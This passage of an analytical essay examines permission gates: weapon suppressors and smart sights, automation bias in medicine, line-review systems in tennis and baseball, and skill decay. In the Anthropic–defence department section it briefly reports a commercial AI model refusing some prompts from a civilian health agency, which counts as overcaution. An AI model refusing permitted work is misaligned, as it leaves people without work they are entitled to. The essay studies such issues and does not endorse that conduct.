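Galliott and Scholz are less persuasive about an enemy who blinds the weapon's camera. They argue that the weapon then no longer needs to check for a protected site, because such a site would not defend itself this way. But an air-defence unit parked beside a hospital could blind the camera, and the hospital would still need protection.

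Small changes to an object can fool image-recognition software. In one experiment that Galliott and Scholz discuss, markings that resembled ordinary wear made a program read every altered stop sign as a speed-limit sign. A second team found that this result depended on the first team's having cropped the images to the sign by hand. When the software had to find the sign in the full scene, it recognised the altered signs every time.

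That is reassuring about one trick on one kind of sign, but it gives no error rate for a faded, dusty red crescent seen at night through a missile's seeker. Galliott and Scholz call for more research and suggest that countries share images and code so that everyone can test the software in realistic conditions.

If few strikes are aimed at marked hospitals by mistake, false alarms could easily outnumber correct stops, as they do in banking. Aborting a lawful strike does little harm when the target will still be there tomorrow, but may do terrible harm if the strike was meant to protect soldiers about to be overrun.

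A commander may start to treat the absence of an abort as legal clearance to attack. This automation bias would be particularly dangerous if the system checked only for a short list of protected symbols, because most civilians do not live or work under one.

Suppose 100 strikes would hit civilians by mistake, 10 of them at marked sites. A suppressor that stops nine of those 10 leaves 91 mistaken strikes, so the benefit would disappear if commanders made about 10% more mistakes. If half of the 100 strikes were at marked sites, commanders would have to make over 80% more mistakes to cancel the benefit.

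The danger could be smaller if the weapon displayed what it had checked ("no protected symbol seen") instead of a general approval. The law already puts the duty to verify a target on the people who plan and decide on the attack, so they do not have legal clearance just because the weapon did not block it.

### Rifle sights and personalised guns

Armies and gun owners already use simpler gates. The Israeli company Smart Shooter makes a rifle sight called SMASH, which the British and American armies have bought, largely to shoot down small drones. The soldier locks the sight onto a target and squeezes the trigger. The sight tracks the target, calculates where the bullet would go and holds the shot until it predicts a hit. If it never predicts one, the rifle does not fire, but the soldier can switch to using SMASH as an ordinary sight.

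A sight like this may spare bystanders by preventing stray shots. It does not check whether the target is lawful, so it would release an accurate shot at a soldier with raised hands.

In 2015 the security researchers Runa Sandvik and Michael Auger hacked a comparable sight, made by the American company TrackingPoint, through its wireless connection. They could make the rifle miss or prevent it from firing, but they could not make it fire, because someone still had to pull the trigger.

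Other guns check who is holding them. Galliott and Scholz mention a pistol stolen from a police officer and used to kill, and suggest that a weapon could block unauthorised users from firing it. Biofire, a company in Colorado, sells a handgun that unlocks only when it recognises an enrolled user's fingerprint or face.

An owner with small children may want a gun to stay locked when its recognition system fails, but a police officer may not, because the officer could die if the gun fails to recognise them in a struggle. The US National Institute of Justice's 2016 specifications for police pistols with such locks required that the gun still be able to fire if the lock malfunctioned.

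A badly designed gun lock can let the wrong person fire and can also stop the owner from firing. The German company Armatix made a pistol designed to fire only near a matching wristwatch. In 2017 a hacker known as Plore fired one without the watch by holding about $15 worth of magnets against it. Plore also showed that a radio transmitter could stop the pistol from firing for its owner.

Independent reliability figures are scarce for all these products. Smart Shooter's slogan, "One Shot – One Hit", is a sales claim, and even a measured hit rate would not show how often the sight blocked a shot that a soldier needed. For a personalised gun, a useful test would measure how often it blocks an authorised user whose hands are wet, gloved or bloody, who is in the dark, or who has under a second to draw.

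The weapon gates differ in what they check and in what they do without a clear answer:

| Gate | What it checks | Without a clear answer | What it still lets through |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Permissive action link | The code | Stays locked | A reckless order with the right code |
| Arkin's governor | Laws of war and rules of engagement | Suppresses the attack | An attack on people the robot has misidentified |
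| Minimal suppressor | Unexpected symbols, sites and signs of surrender | Lets the strike continue | An unlawful strike on an unmarked building |
| SMASH sight | Whether the bullet will hit | Holds the shot until the soldier changes mode | An accurate shot at the wrong person |
| Biofire handgun | The user's fingerprint or face | Stays locked | Any shot by an enrolled user |

### Whether a veto counts as human control

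Public debate about AI weapons mostly concerns machines that start attacks. The US defence department defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator (quoted in *Meaningful Human Command*, 2023). On 18 November 2026, the International Committee of the Red Cross called on states to preserve "meaningful human control over the use of force" (*Autonomous weapons*, 2026).

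A suppressor on a missile that an officer has aimed is not an autonomous weapon under the US Department of Defense's definition, because it does not select a target or begin an attack. Galliott and Scholz worry that a ban on AI in weapons would prevent such devices. A complete ban would do so, but they would still be allowed if the ban covered only autonomous weapons as the department defines them.

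It is less clear that a veto satisfies the demand for human control. If a person chooses each target and the gate can only cancel the strike, the person keeps control over the decision to use force, which is what matters most to the ICRC. The commander loses some power to make the weapon fire, but that loss alone cannot cause an attack that no human chose.

Adding the same suppressor to a drone that picks its own targets would change much less. The drone might avoid hospitals, but no person would have decided on the individual attacks, and limiting a machine's choices is not a substitute for having a person make them.

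In a harder case between the two, an officer might approve a hundred computer-generated targets in an hour, expecting the suppressor to block the bad ones. A human has formally ordered every strike, and the suppressor can still only block strikes, but nobody has thought seriously about most of the targets. Whether this counts as meaningful control depends on how much time and information the officer has, which an inspector could not learn by examining the suppressor.

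No treaty settles the question yet. Countries in the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which decides by consensus, ended a week of talks in Geneva on 21 November. ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that they agreed to "elaborate" a possible accord by 2028 but did not commit to binding rules. Brazil and six other countries had proposed starting negotiations on a rulebook.

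In *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, Løvold (2026) recounts that a draft from about 2 a.m. would have had states "negotiate" an instrument that included "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and both were gone by 3.30 a.m. Løvold writes for Lex International, a legal group that wanted a treaty, and argues that states will now have to pursue one elsewhere.

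Existing law requires states to review the legality of each new weapon, and Galliott and Scholz propose making the ability to recognise protected objects a recommended standard in those reviews. This is a smaller step that would not need a new treaty. Governments that refuse limits on autonomous weapons might accept it more readily, though they could also cite the suppressors as a reason no further limits are necessary.

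### Whether a supplier may hold a veto

Armed forces normally decide which actions their weapons will block. In 2026, a dispute between Anthropic and the US defence department raised the question of whether the company that supplies an AI model may also impose limits.

Anthropic supplied the department with versions of its Claude model under terms that allowed offensive cyber operations and much intelligence work but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The department wanted a contract that permitted "all lawful uses". At a meeting on 24 February, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the company that other suppliers "would never hold any veto power" over the department, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). Anthropic refused to drop the two limits. On 27 February,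 Hegseth accused it of trying to "seize veto power" over military operations and ordered officials to designate it a supply-chain risk.

Nothing in the software enforced the limits, so they were not a permission gate. The court found it undisputed that Anthropic could not see the department's prompts, or alter or shut down a model once the department had deployed it. An official who broke the terms would have breached a contract, but the company could not have stopped the action. By contrast, when a civilian agency, the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, used the ordinary commercial model in 2025, the model refused some prompts. Anthropic then worked with the agency and its contractors to fix the problem.

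The department says the company wanted a stronger veto. Emil Michael, the under secretary who led the negotiations, said Anthropic's leaders told officials in December 2025 that the officials would have to call the company in real time for an exception. Such an arrangement would be a hard stop that only the supplier could override, and soldiers would suffer the consequences of any delay. The court found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any restriction on operational decisions beyond its usage terms.

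The argument against a supplier's veto is mainly that elected leaders and commanders, unlike a software company, are accountable for a war. Thayer (2026), writing for the America First Policy Institute in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, argues that a supplier creates operational uncertainty when it reserves control over lawful military uses. The department also feared that Anthropic might disable or alter the model during an operation, though it later backed away from its claim that the company had the access to do so.

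Anthropic bases its case on its knowledge, as the supplier, of its own product. Dario Amodei, its chief executive, told the department that the limits came from understanding how the models fail, and that Claude was not reliable enough for lethal autonomous warfare. He accepted that the department makes military decisions and offered to help it move to another supplier. On this view, Anthropic was declining to sell its model for two purposes, and the department remained free to buy another company's model.

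The courts have split over the department's response. On 27 August the district court ruled that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its public criticism, but said the department may choose any supplier it likes. On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington, ruling 2–1 under a different statute, upheld the department's decision to exclude the company. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, the majority reasoned that weighing the risks of new technology was the secretary's responsibility. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks it probably will, because the court has reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018.

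The courts disagree about what the government may do to a company whose conditions it rejects. Neither ruling gives a supplier a right to control how an army uses its product or forbids a supplier from offering a product with conditions.

The form of the limit matters more than the word "veto" suggests. A commander can plan around a written prohibition that both sides agreed in advance, or buy a different model, but cannot plan around a decision that depends on who answers the phone. The supplier and the department also have different incentives. A supplier suffers if its model is used in an atrocity and loses little when a blocked operation leaves soldiers exposed, so it may set its limits too strictly. The department bears the loss of those soldiers directly, and may give too little weight to foreign civilians or to Americans under surveillance.

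## How people decide when they know a gate will check them

A gate delivers its full benefit only if people make no more slips than they did without it, but knowing that it will check them may change how they decide.

### Three possible responses

Suppose a tired doctor is unsure of a dose and knows that software will check her order. She may skip looking the dose up, because the software should catch a mistake. The *safety-net* hypothesis predicts this behavior, and that people become less accurate when they know a gate will check them. She may instead look the dose up twice, because a block would show the pharmacist that she was wrong.

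She may also take as much care as before but lean towards whichever mistake will cause her less trouble. The cost rule shows why, if we apply it to the doctor instead of the gate. If placing a bad order costs her *a* and holding back a good one costs her *h*, she will place an order that has a probability *p* of being bad when

*p* < *h* / (*a* + *h*)

If *a* is 90 and *h* is 10, she places any order that is less than 10% likely to be bad. A gate could change this threshold even though her knowledge of the drug stays the same. If the gate will probably stop a bad order before it hurts anyone, *a* might fall to 40, and she would accept risks of up to 20%. But if a block also brings an embarrassing phone call, *a* might rise to 190, and she would hold back any order more than 5% likely to be bad.

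### Relying on the gate's silence

*Automation bias in electronic prescribing* (Lyell, Magrabi and colleagues, 2017) divides the mistakes that automation bias causes into two kinds. In an *omission error*, a person misses a danger because the system raised no alert. In a *commission error*, the person follows a wrong alert, for example by dropping a safe drug.

They tested for both in 120 medical students in the last two years of their degrees. Each student prescribed for nine invented patients on a simulated system. Each case listed three or eight drugs to prescribe, one of which was dangerous for that patient. Three cases had no alerts, and the students knew this. In another three, the system flagged only the dangerous drug. In the remaining three, it missed the dangerous drug and flagged a safe one. The students could remove a flagged drug or override the alert with a reason, and could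 look up any drug in a standard reference.

| Share of cases in which students | No alerts | Correct alerts | Wrong alerts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Missed the dangerous drug | 49.1% | 8.3% | 77.8% |
| Dropped a safe drug | 7.4% | 5.3% | 64.3% |

Working alone, the students missed about half of the dangerous drugs, so correct alerts helped them a great deal. When the system failed to flag a dangerous drug, they did much worse than with no system. The instructions told them that the alerts were occasionally wrong and that they should always check the drug reference. Interruptions and longer drug lists made no detectable difference, which counts against the idea that people rely on automation only when they are overloaded.

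These figures also give a rough idea of how many dangerous orders an alert system must flag to do more good than harm. If it flags a share *s* of them, students will miss 8.3% of the flagged orders and 77.8% of the rest. Their overall miss rate will be lower than the 49.1% without the system only if *s* is above about 41%. Below that, automation bias outweighs the system's benefit. Automation bias also reduces the benefit of a better system. If the system flagged 90% of dangerous orders, students would miss about 15% overall, compared with about 12% if they stayed as alert to unflagged orders as they were without the system.

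Silence alone may not explain the 77.8%. Every case with a missed danger also had a false alert, and a student who had just removed the flagged drug may have thought the problem was solved and stopped looking. An experiment with silent failures and no false alerts would separate the two effects.

The students also differed from working doctors in important ways. Their average age was 24, fewer than 6% had any training in electronic prescribing, and no real patient could come to harm. Every case contained a dangerous drug, whereas a hospital doctor may check hundreds of orders before finding one and so has much less reason to keep looking.

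The figure for commission errors probably overstates the problem in a busy hospital. The students obeyed nearly two-thirds of the false alerts, whereas hospital doctors override most of the alerts they see. But doctors who ignore alerts may still take the absence of one as a sign that nothing is wrong.

### Trials with professionals

Experience gives people limited protection against wrong AI feedback. *The impact of AI feedback on the accuracy of diagnosis* reports a radiography experiment in which wrong AI feedback lowered accuracy by 4.8 percentage points across all participants and by 9.6 points among the students.

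A mammography experiment by Dratsch and colleagues found much larger effects. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. According to *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, wrong suggestions cut the share of correct ratings from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones.

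Training in AI does not reliably protect doctors from AI errors either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial of 44 physicians in Pakistan in the summer of 2025. All had completed a 20-hour course in using AI and could choose whether to consult ChatGPT about six invented patients. NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% consulted it, and that physicians given ChatGPT answers with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnostic reasoning than the other group.

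Other trials found much less harm. In a randomised trial of an AI system for reading lung pathology, *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026), adopting a wrong AI answer made the diagnosis worse in only 0.2% of observations. Part of the gap arises because the 0.2% is a share of all observations, including the many in which the AI was right, while the mammography figures cover only the cases in which it was wrong. If an AI errs on 2% of cases and people follow half of its errors, they will go wrong on 1% of all cases. A hospital deciding whether to buy the system needs the overall figure, but anyone who wants to know whether its doctors still check for themselves needs to know how often they follow the AI when it is wrong.

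Asking the doctors instead would be risky. In *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes*, a pilot study mostly of nurses, participants rated wrong recommendations as less trustworthy on average but still accepted half of them. The paper contrasts this with a 2025 study in which 223 dermatologists relied little on AI advice of any kind.

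All of these trials tested advisers, which give an answer, whereas a gate that passes an order only doesn't object to it. The Lyell experiment is still the closest test of how people respond when a gate doesn't object.

### Attempts to reduce automation bias

Telling people to double-check did not prevent the errors in Lyell's experiment, and making them open the drug reference might not be enough either. Lyell and colleagues cite earlier studies in which some people followed bad advice even after viewing all the information that contradicted it, an effect known as "looking but not seeing".

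Giving reasons can make a wrong answer more persuasive. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), a language model's help raised the accuracy of 46 physicians from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the physicians judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, they were more likely to adopt correct advice (77% against 34%) but much less likely to reject wrong advice (35% against 92%). Because the physicians rated the sources, some may have called a source supportive because they already found the answer convincing. Still, a gate that gives a wrong explanation for a block may persuade more doctors to drop a safe drug than one that gives no explanation.

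An AI can also withhold its answer when it is unsure. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (2025) tested this with clinicians. On cases the AI got wrong, they were right 63% of the time alone, 53% with the AI, and 62% when the AI could abstain. Abstaining recovered nearly all the lost accuracy, but it also led clinicians to miss more diagnoses. They may have taken an abstention as mild evidence that nothing was wrong. This is one more reason for a gate to show clearly when it has not checked an order.

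*International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people reviewed an AI's suggested labels and were less likely to correct a wrong one when the correction took extra work. This suggests that a tedious override will increase commission errors at a gate, because some people will drop a sound action to avoid the trouble. In a pathology experiment, *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), automation bias appeared in about 7% of cases. Time pressure did not make it more frequent but seemed to make it more severe.

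### Line calls in tennis

Tennis officials face a different kind of check. They make each call without seeing the machine's result, and a screen may then show the whole stadium that they were wrong.

From 2006, tennis players at many professional tournaments could challenge a line call. The Hawk-Eye camera system would then show where the ball had landed, and its result replaced the official's call. Officials knew in advance that a machine might overrule them, so Hawk-Eye is a good test of how people respond to that knowledge. It differs from a permission gate because it checks a call only after it is made, and only if a player challenges it.

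It is also unusually easy to tell who was right. Hawk-Eye had recorded ball positions at some tournaments before players could challenge calls. In *Human Responses to Algorithmic Correction*, Almog, Gauriot and colleagues (2026) used those records to compare 109 men's matches played without review to 589 matches played with it. They reconstructed the officials' original calls, including those Hawk-Eye later reversed.

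Officials became more willing to call close balls in once their calls could be reviewed. Without review, they wrongly called "in" about 25% of the balls that landed up to 20 mm outside the line. With review, that rate was 8.6 percentage points higher. Officials also made fewer mistaken "out" calls on balls that had landed just inside, within the same 20 mm distance, and that error rate fell by 4.1 points.

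Almog and colleagues attribute the shift to what happens after a call is reversed. Suppose an official wrongly calls a ball in during a rally and the player challenges. Hawk-Eye shows that the ball was out and the challenger wins the point, which settles the matter. If the official wrongly calls a ball out, the call stops the rally. After the reversal, the chair umpire must decide whether the player facing the shot could have returned it, and then award the point or order a replay. The players may dispute that decision too. An official who is unsure can avoid this by calling the ball in.

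Hawk-Eye review corrected about 34% of mistaken "in" calls and only 22% of mistaken "out" calls, yet officials moved towards mistaken "in" calls. Fear of exposure alone would not explain that shift. The shift fits the explanation based on the remedy, in which officials care most about how much trouble follows.

Learning could also account for part of the shift. Without review, officials called only 42.8% of balls within 20 mm of the line "in", and they made more mistaken "out" calls than mistaken "in" calls. They may have learned from Hawk-Eye that they were too quick to call balls out. After a reversal, officials shifted toward the opposite call on later close balls in the same match. The shift was about 9 points larger per reversal when the mistaken call was "out". Learning alone would not obviously produce that difference, although players' challenges are far from random.

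The size of the shift is uncertain. On its own, the fall in mistaken "out" calls within 20 mm could be due to chance. The contrast between errors just outside the line and errors just inside it is stronger, at 14.5 points. But among only the tournaments observed both with and without review, the contrast fell to 10.2 points and was no longer statistically significant.

These results give little support to the safety-net hypothesis. For balls landing within 100 mm of the line, officials' error rate was 1.1 percentage points lower with review, a difference that could be chance but shows no sign of carelessness. But on serves landing within 20 mm of the line, the hardest calls, the error rate rose by 7.3 points.

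### How the shift changes the value of review

A tournament deciding whether to buy Hawk-Eye might take its officials' past mistakes and subtract the share that the system would correct. That calculation assumes that the officials will keep making the same calls. Almog and colleagues compared it with what happened:

| Mistakes left standing per 100 balls within 100 mm of the line | No review | Review, if officials had not changed | Review, with officials' actual calls |
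| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Mistaken "in" calls | 5.6 | 3.7 | 4.1 |
| Mistaken "out" calls | 8.3 | 6.5 | 4.9 |
| Total | 13.9 | 10.2 | 9.0 |

Review removes 4.9 mistakes per 100 calls, rather than the 3.7 estimated by the simple calculation. That makes review worth about 32% more, if every remaining mistake does equal harm and corrections have no downside.

The answer changes if a mistaken "in" call does more than four times as much harm as a mistaken "out" call. The officials' response left about 0.4 more mistaken "in" calls and 1.6 fewer mistaken "out" calls, so in that case it does more harm than good, and the simple calculation makes review look better than it is. Suppose Hawk-Eye costs $50,000 for a week on one court, with 625 close calls. If a mistaken "out" call costs $400 and a mistaken "in" call costs $4,000, the system is worth buying on the simple calculation but not once the officials'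 response is included.

Corrections also have drawbacks, since a replay doesn't restore the rally that a wrong call interrupted. If correcting a mistake is as bad as leaving it, review can be worthwhile only because officials made about 1.4 fewer mistakes per 100 calls in the first place.

These are raw averages, and the dollar losses are invented. But a hospital that estimates a drug gate's benefit from last year's prescribing errors relies on the same assumption as the tournament. After installing the gate, it could find fewer errors than it predicted, or more of the kind that matters most.

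### Balls and strikes in baseball

Major League Baseball began a similar experiment in 2026. An umpire still calls each pitch a ball or a strike, but the batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately ask a camera system to check the call. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the challenge fails. *Robot umpires flip 54% of challenged calls in ABS debut* (Blum, 2026) reports that the system overturned just over half of the challenged calls in its first season.

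*When the Strike Zone Becomes Algorithmic* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) compares the 2026 season with the previous eleven, using more than four million pitches. The study separately measures where umpires placed the edge of the strike zone and how sharply they distinguished pitches on either side of it. In 2026, the edge moved inwards more than the earlier trend predicted, while the sharpness stayed close to its trend.

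The errors changed accordingly. On standard fastballs near the edge of the strike zone, umpires wrongly called strikes on 25% of pitches outside the zone, down from an average of 42% in earlier years. They still wrongly called balls on about 15% of pitches in the zone. For changeups, a slower pitch, that share rose from 13% to 18%.

There are two problems with reading this as a second Hawk-Eye result. First, the league introduced a new definition of the strike zone in the same season, and umpires may have been following the definition rather than reacting to the challenges. Second, umpires who merely wanted to avoid challenges could have done so by calling more strikes, but they called fewer. Batters challenged 19% to 30% of the time when an umpire wrongly called a strike on a pitch one to three inches outside the zone, while the fielding side challenged 31% to 65% of the time when an umpire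 wrongly called a ball on a pitch inside it. It seems more likely that umpires had been calling too wide a zone by the machine's standard and moved towards that standard.

Changes within a game are better evidence of a response to challenges, because the definition of the zone doesn't change during a game. After the system turned a ball into a strike, umpires called a wider zone along that edge for the rest of the game. After the opposite correction, they seemed to narrow it, though that result could be chance. Neither change was detectable at the start of the umpire's next game. *Avoiding Being Caught*, by Michopoulos, Newberry and colleagues, also covers the 2026 season. According to Almog and colleagues' summary, it found that uneven pressure from challenges can shift umpires' thresholds within games.

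The checks may also have reduced favouritism. In earlier seasons, batters with several All-Star selections tended to get a smaller strike zone. Lee and colleagues found that this advantage narrowed in 2026.

### When a check makes people careful

The students relied on their check and missed more dangers when it failed, while the tennis officials showed no general loss of care. One likely reason is that the officials faced worse consequences for their mistakes. When the software passed a dangerous order, the student saw nothing unusual, nobody else noticed, and the student faced no consequences. A tennis official who made a mistake might see it replayed in front of thousands of people and then have to settle an argument.

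This suggests that people stay careful when the check makes their mistakes visible to them and to others, and when they lose something by being corrected. If one kind of mistake hurts them less than another, they will also shift towards making that kind. If a gate fixes some mistakes and passes the rest without telling anyone, people have little reason not to rely on it.

The comparison is seriously weakened by other differences between the settings. The officials were experienced and had to make each call in a moment, so relying on Hawk-Eye could not have saved them much effort, while the students could save several minutes by not opening the drug reference. The software also gave the students a signal on every order, because the absence of an alert looked like approval, whereas an official whose call goes unchallenged learns only that no player objected.

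None of these studies varied visibility, publicity and cost separately. A hospital could test the effect of visibility fairly easily. It could have pharmacists look for dangerous orders that the gate had passed, report them privately to a randomly chosen half of the doctors, and compare how often the two groups submit dangerous orders afterwards. The pharmacists would have to correct the orders for both groups so that the trial left no patient unprotected.

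Making blocks more public or more painful is riskier. In tennis, a player can challenge a call in either direction, but a veto-only gate checks only the actions that someone submits. If a doctor orders the wrong drug, the gate may block it and her colleagues may hear about it, but the gate has nothing to check if she decides not to order a drug the patient needs. A hospital that published each doctor's number of blocked orders might see the number fall and conclude that prescribing had become safer, when some doctors had only become more reluctant to treat difficult patients.

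## Whether people lose skill behind a gate

A pilot who uses the autopilot stops flying by hand and may lose that skill. A doctor whose orders pass through a gate still chooses the drug and enters the dose, so she gets as much practice at prescribing as before. But she may get less practice at checking her own orders, because the software checks them too.

*Skill decay*, the loss of an ability through lack of practice or feedback, is different from automation bias. A doctor who has only been relying on the gate can go back to careful checking when it breaks, but one whose skill has decayed will miss errors even when she checks carefully.

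### Bainbridge's argument

The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge made the classic case for worry in "Ironies of Automation" (1983), which dealt mainly with the operators of industrial plants. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to a person, who mostly watches but has to take over when something unusual happens. Emergencies demand more skill than routine work, but the operator has had little recent practice. Bainbridge added that the first operators of an automated plant can cope because they once ran it by hand, but their successors will lack that experience.

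Studies of airline pilots partly support this. Casner and colleagues (2014) had 16 airline pilots fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand-flying was mostly intact, even when they said they seldom practised it. They had more trouble keeping track of their position without a map display, working out the next navigational step and recognising failed instruments. However, when Haslbeck and Hoermann (2016) had 126 pilots fly an approach manually, the long-haul pilots, who make few landings a month, strayed further from the correct path than the short-haul pilots. Recent practice predicted accuracy better than total experience did.

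An autopilot does the work itself, so neither study is direct evidence of what a gate would do. Casner's pilots had trouble recognising failures, and this is the more worrying result for gates, because a gate takes over the part of the job that involves noticing when something is wrong. A prescribing gate catches the errors its designers anticipated, such as a listed drug interaction. If the doctor has misdiagnosed the patient, the order may break no rule, and only her own checking can catch the mistake. A doctor who trained entirely behind a gate may never have formed the habit of checking her own work.

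### How a gate could teach

A gate could also improve people's skill, because each correct block shows them a mistake moments after they make it. To learn from a block, they need to know the reason for it, which is easier to get from a written rule than from a model's score.

The block also has to be right most of the time. In the invented bank example, only 8.3% of blocked payments were fraudulent, so a customer who took each block as a lesson would usually learn the wrong thing. And the person needs to find out what happened afterwards. A doctor who drops a blocked drug won't learn whether the patient needed it unless someone tells her.

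People learn slowly from even a good gate if they rarely make mistakes. Suppose a doctor writes 100 orders a week, makes a dangerous slip in 1 order out of 1,000, and has a gate that catches 80% of these slips. The gate will correctly block one of her orders about once every three months.

People who are still learning may have the most to lose. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, Shen and Tamkin (2026) had 52 software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library, and those who used AI scored 17% lower on a later skills test. The timing of help also seems to matter. INSEAD Knowledge describes a chess-training study in which students who could use AI whenever they liked learned less than half as much as students whose help the system regulated. A gate normally responds only after the person has decided, but a doctor who enters a guess to see whether the software rejects it is using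 the gate as help on demand.

### Umpires with a machine's help

The strongest evidence of lost skill comes from baseball leagues that gave umpires automated ball-and-strike calls and then took them away. In these systems, the umpire usually hears the machine's call through an earpiece and announces it. Cho (2024), in *Essays on Human Capital*, found that umpires' accuracy rose with this help and fell substantially below its original level once they lost it. The drop was larger for those who had used the system longer. Umpires who had used it for a full season had not fully recovered by the end of the next season.

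Cho rejects lack of practice as the sole cause of the decline, because the pandemic cancelled a season and let him see what happened to umpires who had only stopped working. The umpires who had used the machine also became worse at judging whether a runner was safe, which getting used to the machine's strike zone would not explain. Perhaps announcing a machine's calls for a season weakens umpires' habit of making their own.

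That would be encouraging for the use of gates, since the initiator still has to form an answer, but less so if the initiator is a doctor who enters guesses.

Baseball umpires improved when a machine graded their calls instead of acting as a gate. Cameras began recording every pitch in all the major-league stadiums in 2008, and a labour agreement the next year tied incentives to the measurements. *The psychophysics of home plate umpire calls* (Flannagan, Mills and Goldstone, 2024) analysed 3,001,019 calls by 121 umpires from 2008 to 2015. The umpires became about 33% more consistent at the edge of the strike zone, and younger umpires improved faster. The estimates imply that over ten years a 30-year-old would become 47% more consistent, and a 60-year-old who started out equally consistent would become 25% more consistent.

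The umpires' bias towards the home team stayed at about 0.2 inches of extra strike zone for the home pitcher, which suggests that feedback on overall accuracy will not necessarily remove a particular bias. The study had no comparison group, and the league introduced monitoring, training and incentives at nearly the same time, so it can't show how much the feedback contributed.

The challenge system of 2026 is closer to a gate, because the machine rules only after the umpire has made a call. Umpires' ability to separate balls from strikes stayed near its earlier upward trend that season. Lee and colleagues found no consistent sign that having a call overturned improved this ability for the rest of the game.

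One reason may be that reversals are rare. The machine overturned 4,525 calls in 1,974 games, or a little over two of the roughly 150 calls an umpire makes per game. One season is also too short to rule out a slow decline in skill, and these umpires had learned to call pitches long before the system arrived.

### Colonoscopy with and without AI

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to search the bowel for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. Some clinics use AI that marks suspicious spots on the screen. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. The centres then used the tool only on some days, so the researchers could compare examinations done without AI before and after its introduction.

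Before the AI tool arrived, the doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients. Afterwards, on days without AI, they found one in 22.4% of 648 patients. Allowing for sampling error, that six-point fall could be as small as 1.6 points or as large as 10.5. Each of the 19 doctors had done more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

The result comes from an observational study, and there are good reasons to doubt that lost skill explains all of it. Poland suspended its screening programme on 1 January 2022, in the middle of the study. The centres took more patients from their waiting lists, and the number of examinations in the study rose from 795 in the first three months to 1,382 in the second. Budzyń and colleagues adjusted for the patients' age and sex, but they could not adjust for everything that changed when the centres became busier.

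The fall was also uneven. The rate for the five female doctors fell from 37.5% to 22.4%, while the rate for the 14 male doctors fell from 25.2% to 22.4%, though this difference could be due to chance. Rates also fell furthest at the centres where they had been highest. Some of this may be regression to the mean, in which unusually high results tend to be followed by more ordinary ones.

The most puzzling result is that detection on days with AI was 25.3%, lower than before the clinics had any AI. An earlier randomised trial had found that the same tool raised detection by about 20%. The study doesn't establish whether the doctors had lost enough skill to cancel the tool's help or something else had lowered detection on all days, with or without AI.

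In a published letter replying to the study under the same title, *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025) suggest that the doctors may have been reallocating their skills. A doctor with a reliable tool might spend less effort scanning for growths and more on exposing the whole bowel wall. They think this becomes unsafe only when hospitals fail to preserve the skills doctors need when the tool is absent or wrong. Budzyń and colleagues answered that their study was meant to generate hypotheses, and called for rigorous trials.

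A longer study found no decline. *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, an editorial from October 2025, discusses work by Okumura and colleagues that covered more than 4,700 matched colonoscopies at one centre over three years. Doctors who were already good at finding adenomas improved, even when they worked without AI. Weaker doctors did not change. This is nearly the opposite of the Polish pattern, in which the best centres declined most. But the study team included developers of the AI system, and none of the doctors were beginners.

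A hospital might accept some loss of skill if the tool helps enough and is almost always available. *AI lifts adenoma detection across all skill levels* (Calafiore, 2026) reports on a study of over 334,000 colonoscopies at American veterans' hospitals, in which detection rose with AI whatever the doctor's skill. The same trade-off applies to a gate, except that it can miss errors even when it is working normally, and the doctor needs her own skill to catch them.

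### Which studies tested a gate

None of these studies tested a permission gate:

| Study | What the machine did | When the person saw its answer |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Cho | Called the pitch | Before announcing the call |
| Budzyń and colleagues; Okumura and colleagues | Marked suspicious spots | During the search |
| Flannagan and colleagues | Graded the calls | After the call, which stood |
| Lee and colleagues | Reviewed challenged calls | After the call, which it could reverse |

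The two studies that found a decline in skill tested assistance, where people see the answer before they finish deciding. In the two studies where people saw the answer afterwards, skill held steady or improved. This is some evidence that people lose less skill with a gate than with an adviser. The evidence is weak because Okumura and colleagues also tested assistance and found no decline, and because umpires are graded on their correct calls as well as their mistakes, while most gates give no feedback on the orders they pass.

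### A test that would settle it

A hospital could test whether doctors lose skill behind a gate by switching the gate off at random and counting the dangerous orders they submit. It would need to run the test in two ways, because doctors who make more mistakes behind a gate may have lost skill or may only be relying on the software to catch their errors.

Suppose one randomly chosen group of doctors works behind the gate for a year and another group works without it. The hospital then switches the gate off for the first group on random days, and announces this on only half of them. The results might look like this:

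| Doctors | Dangerous orders per 10,000 |
| --- | --- |
| No gate all year | 10 |
| Gate all year, told it is off | 12 |
| Gate all year, believe it is on | 18 |

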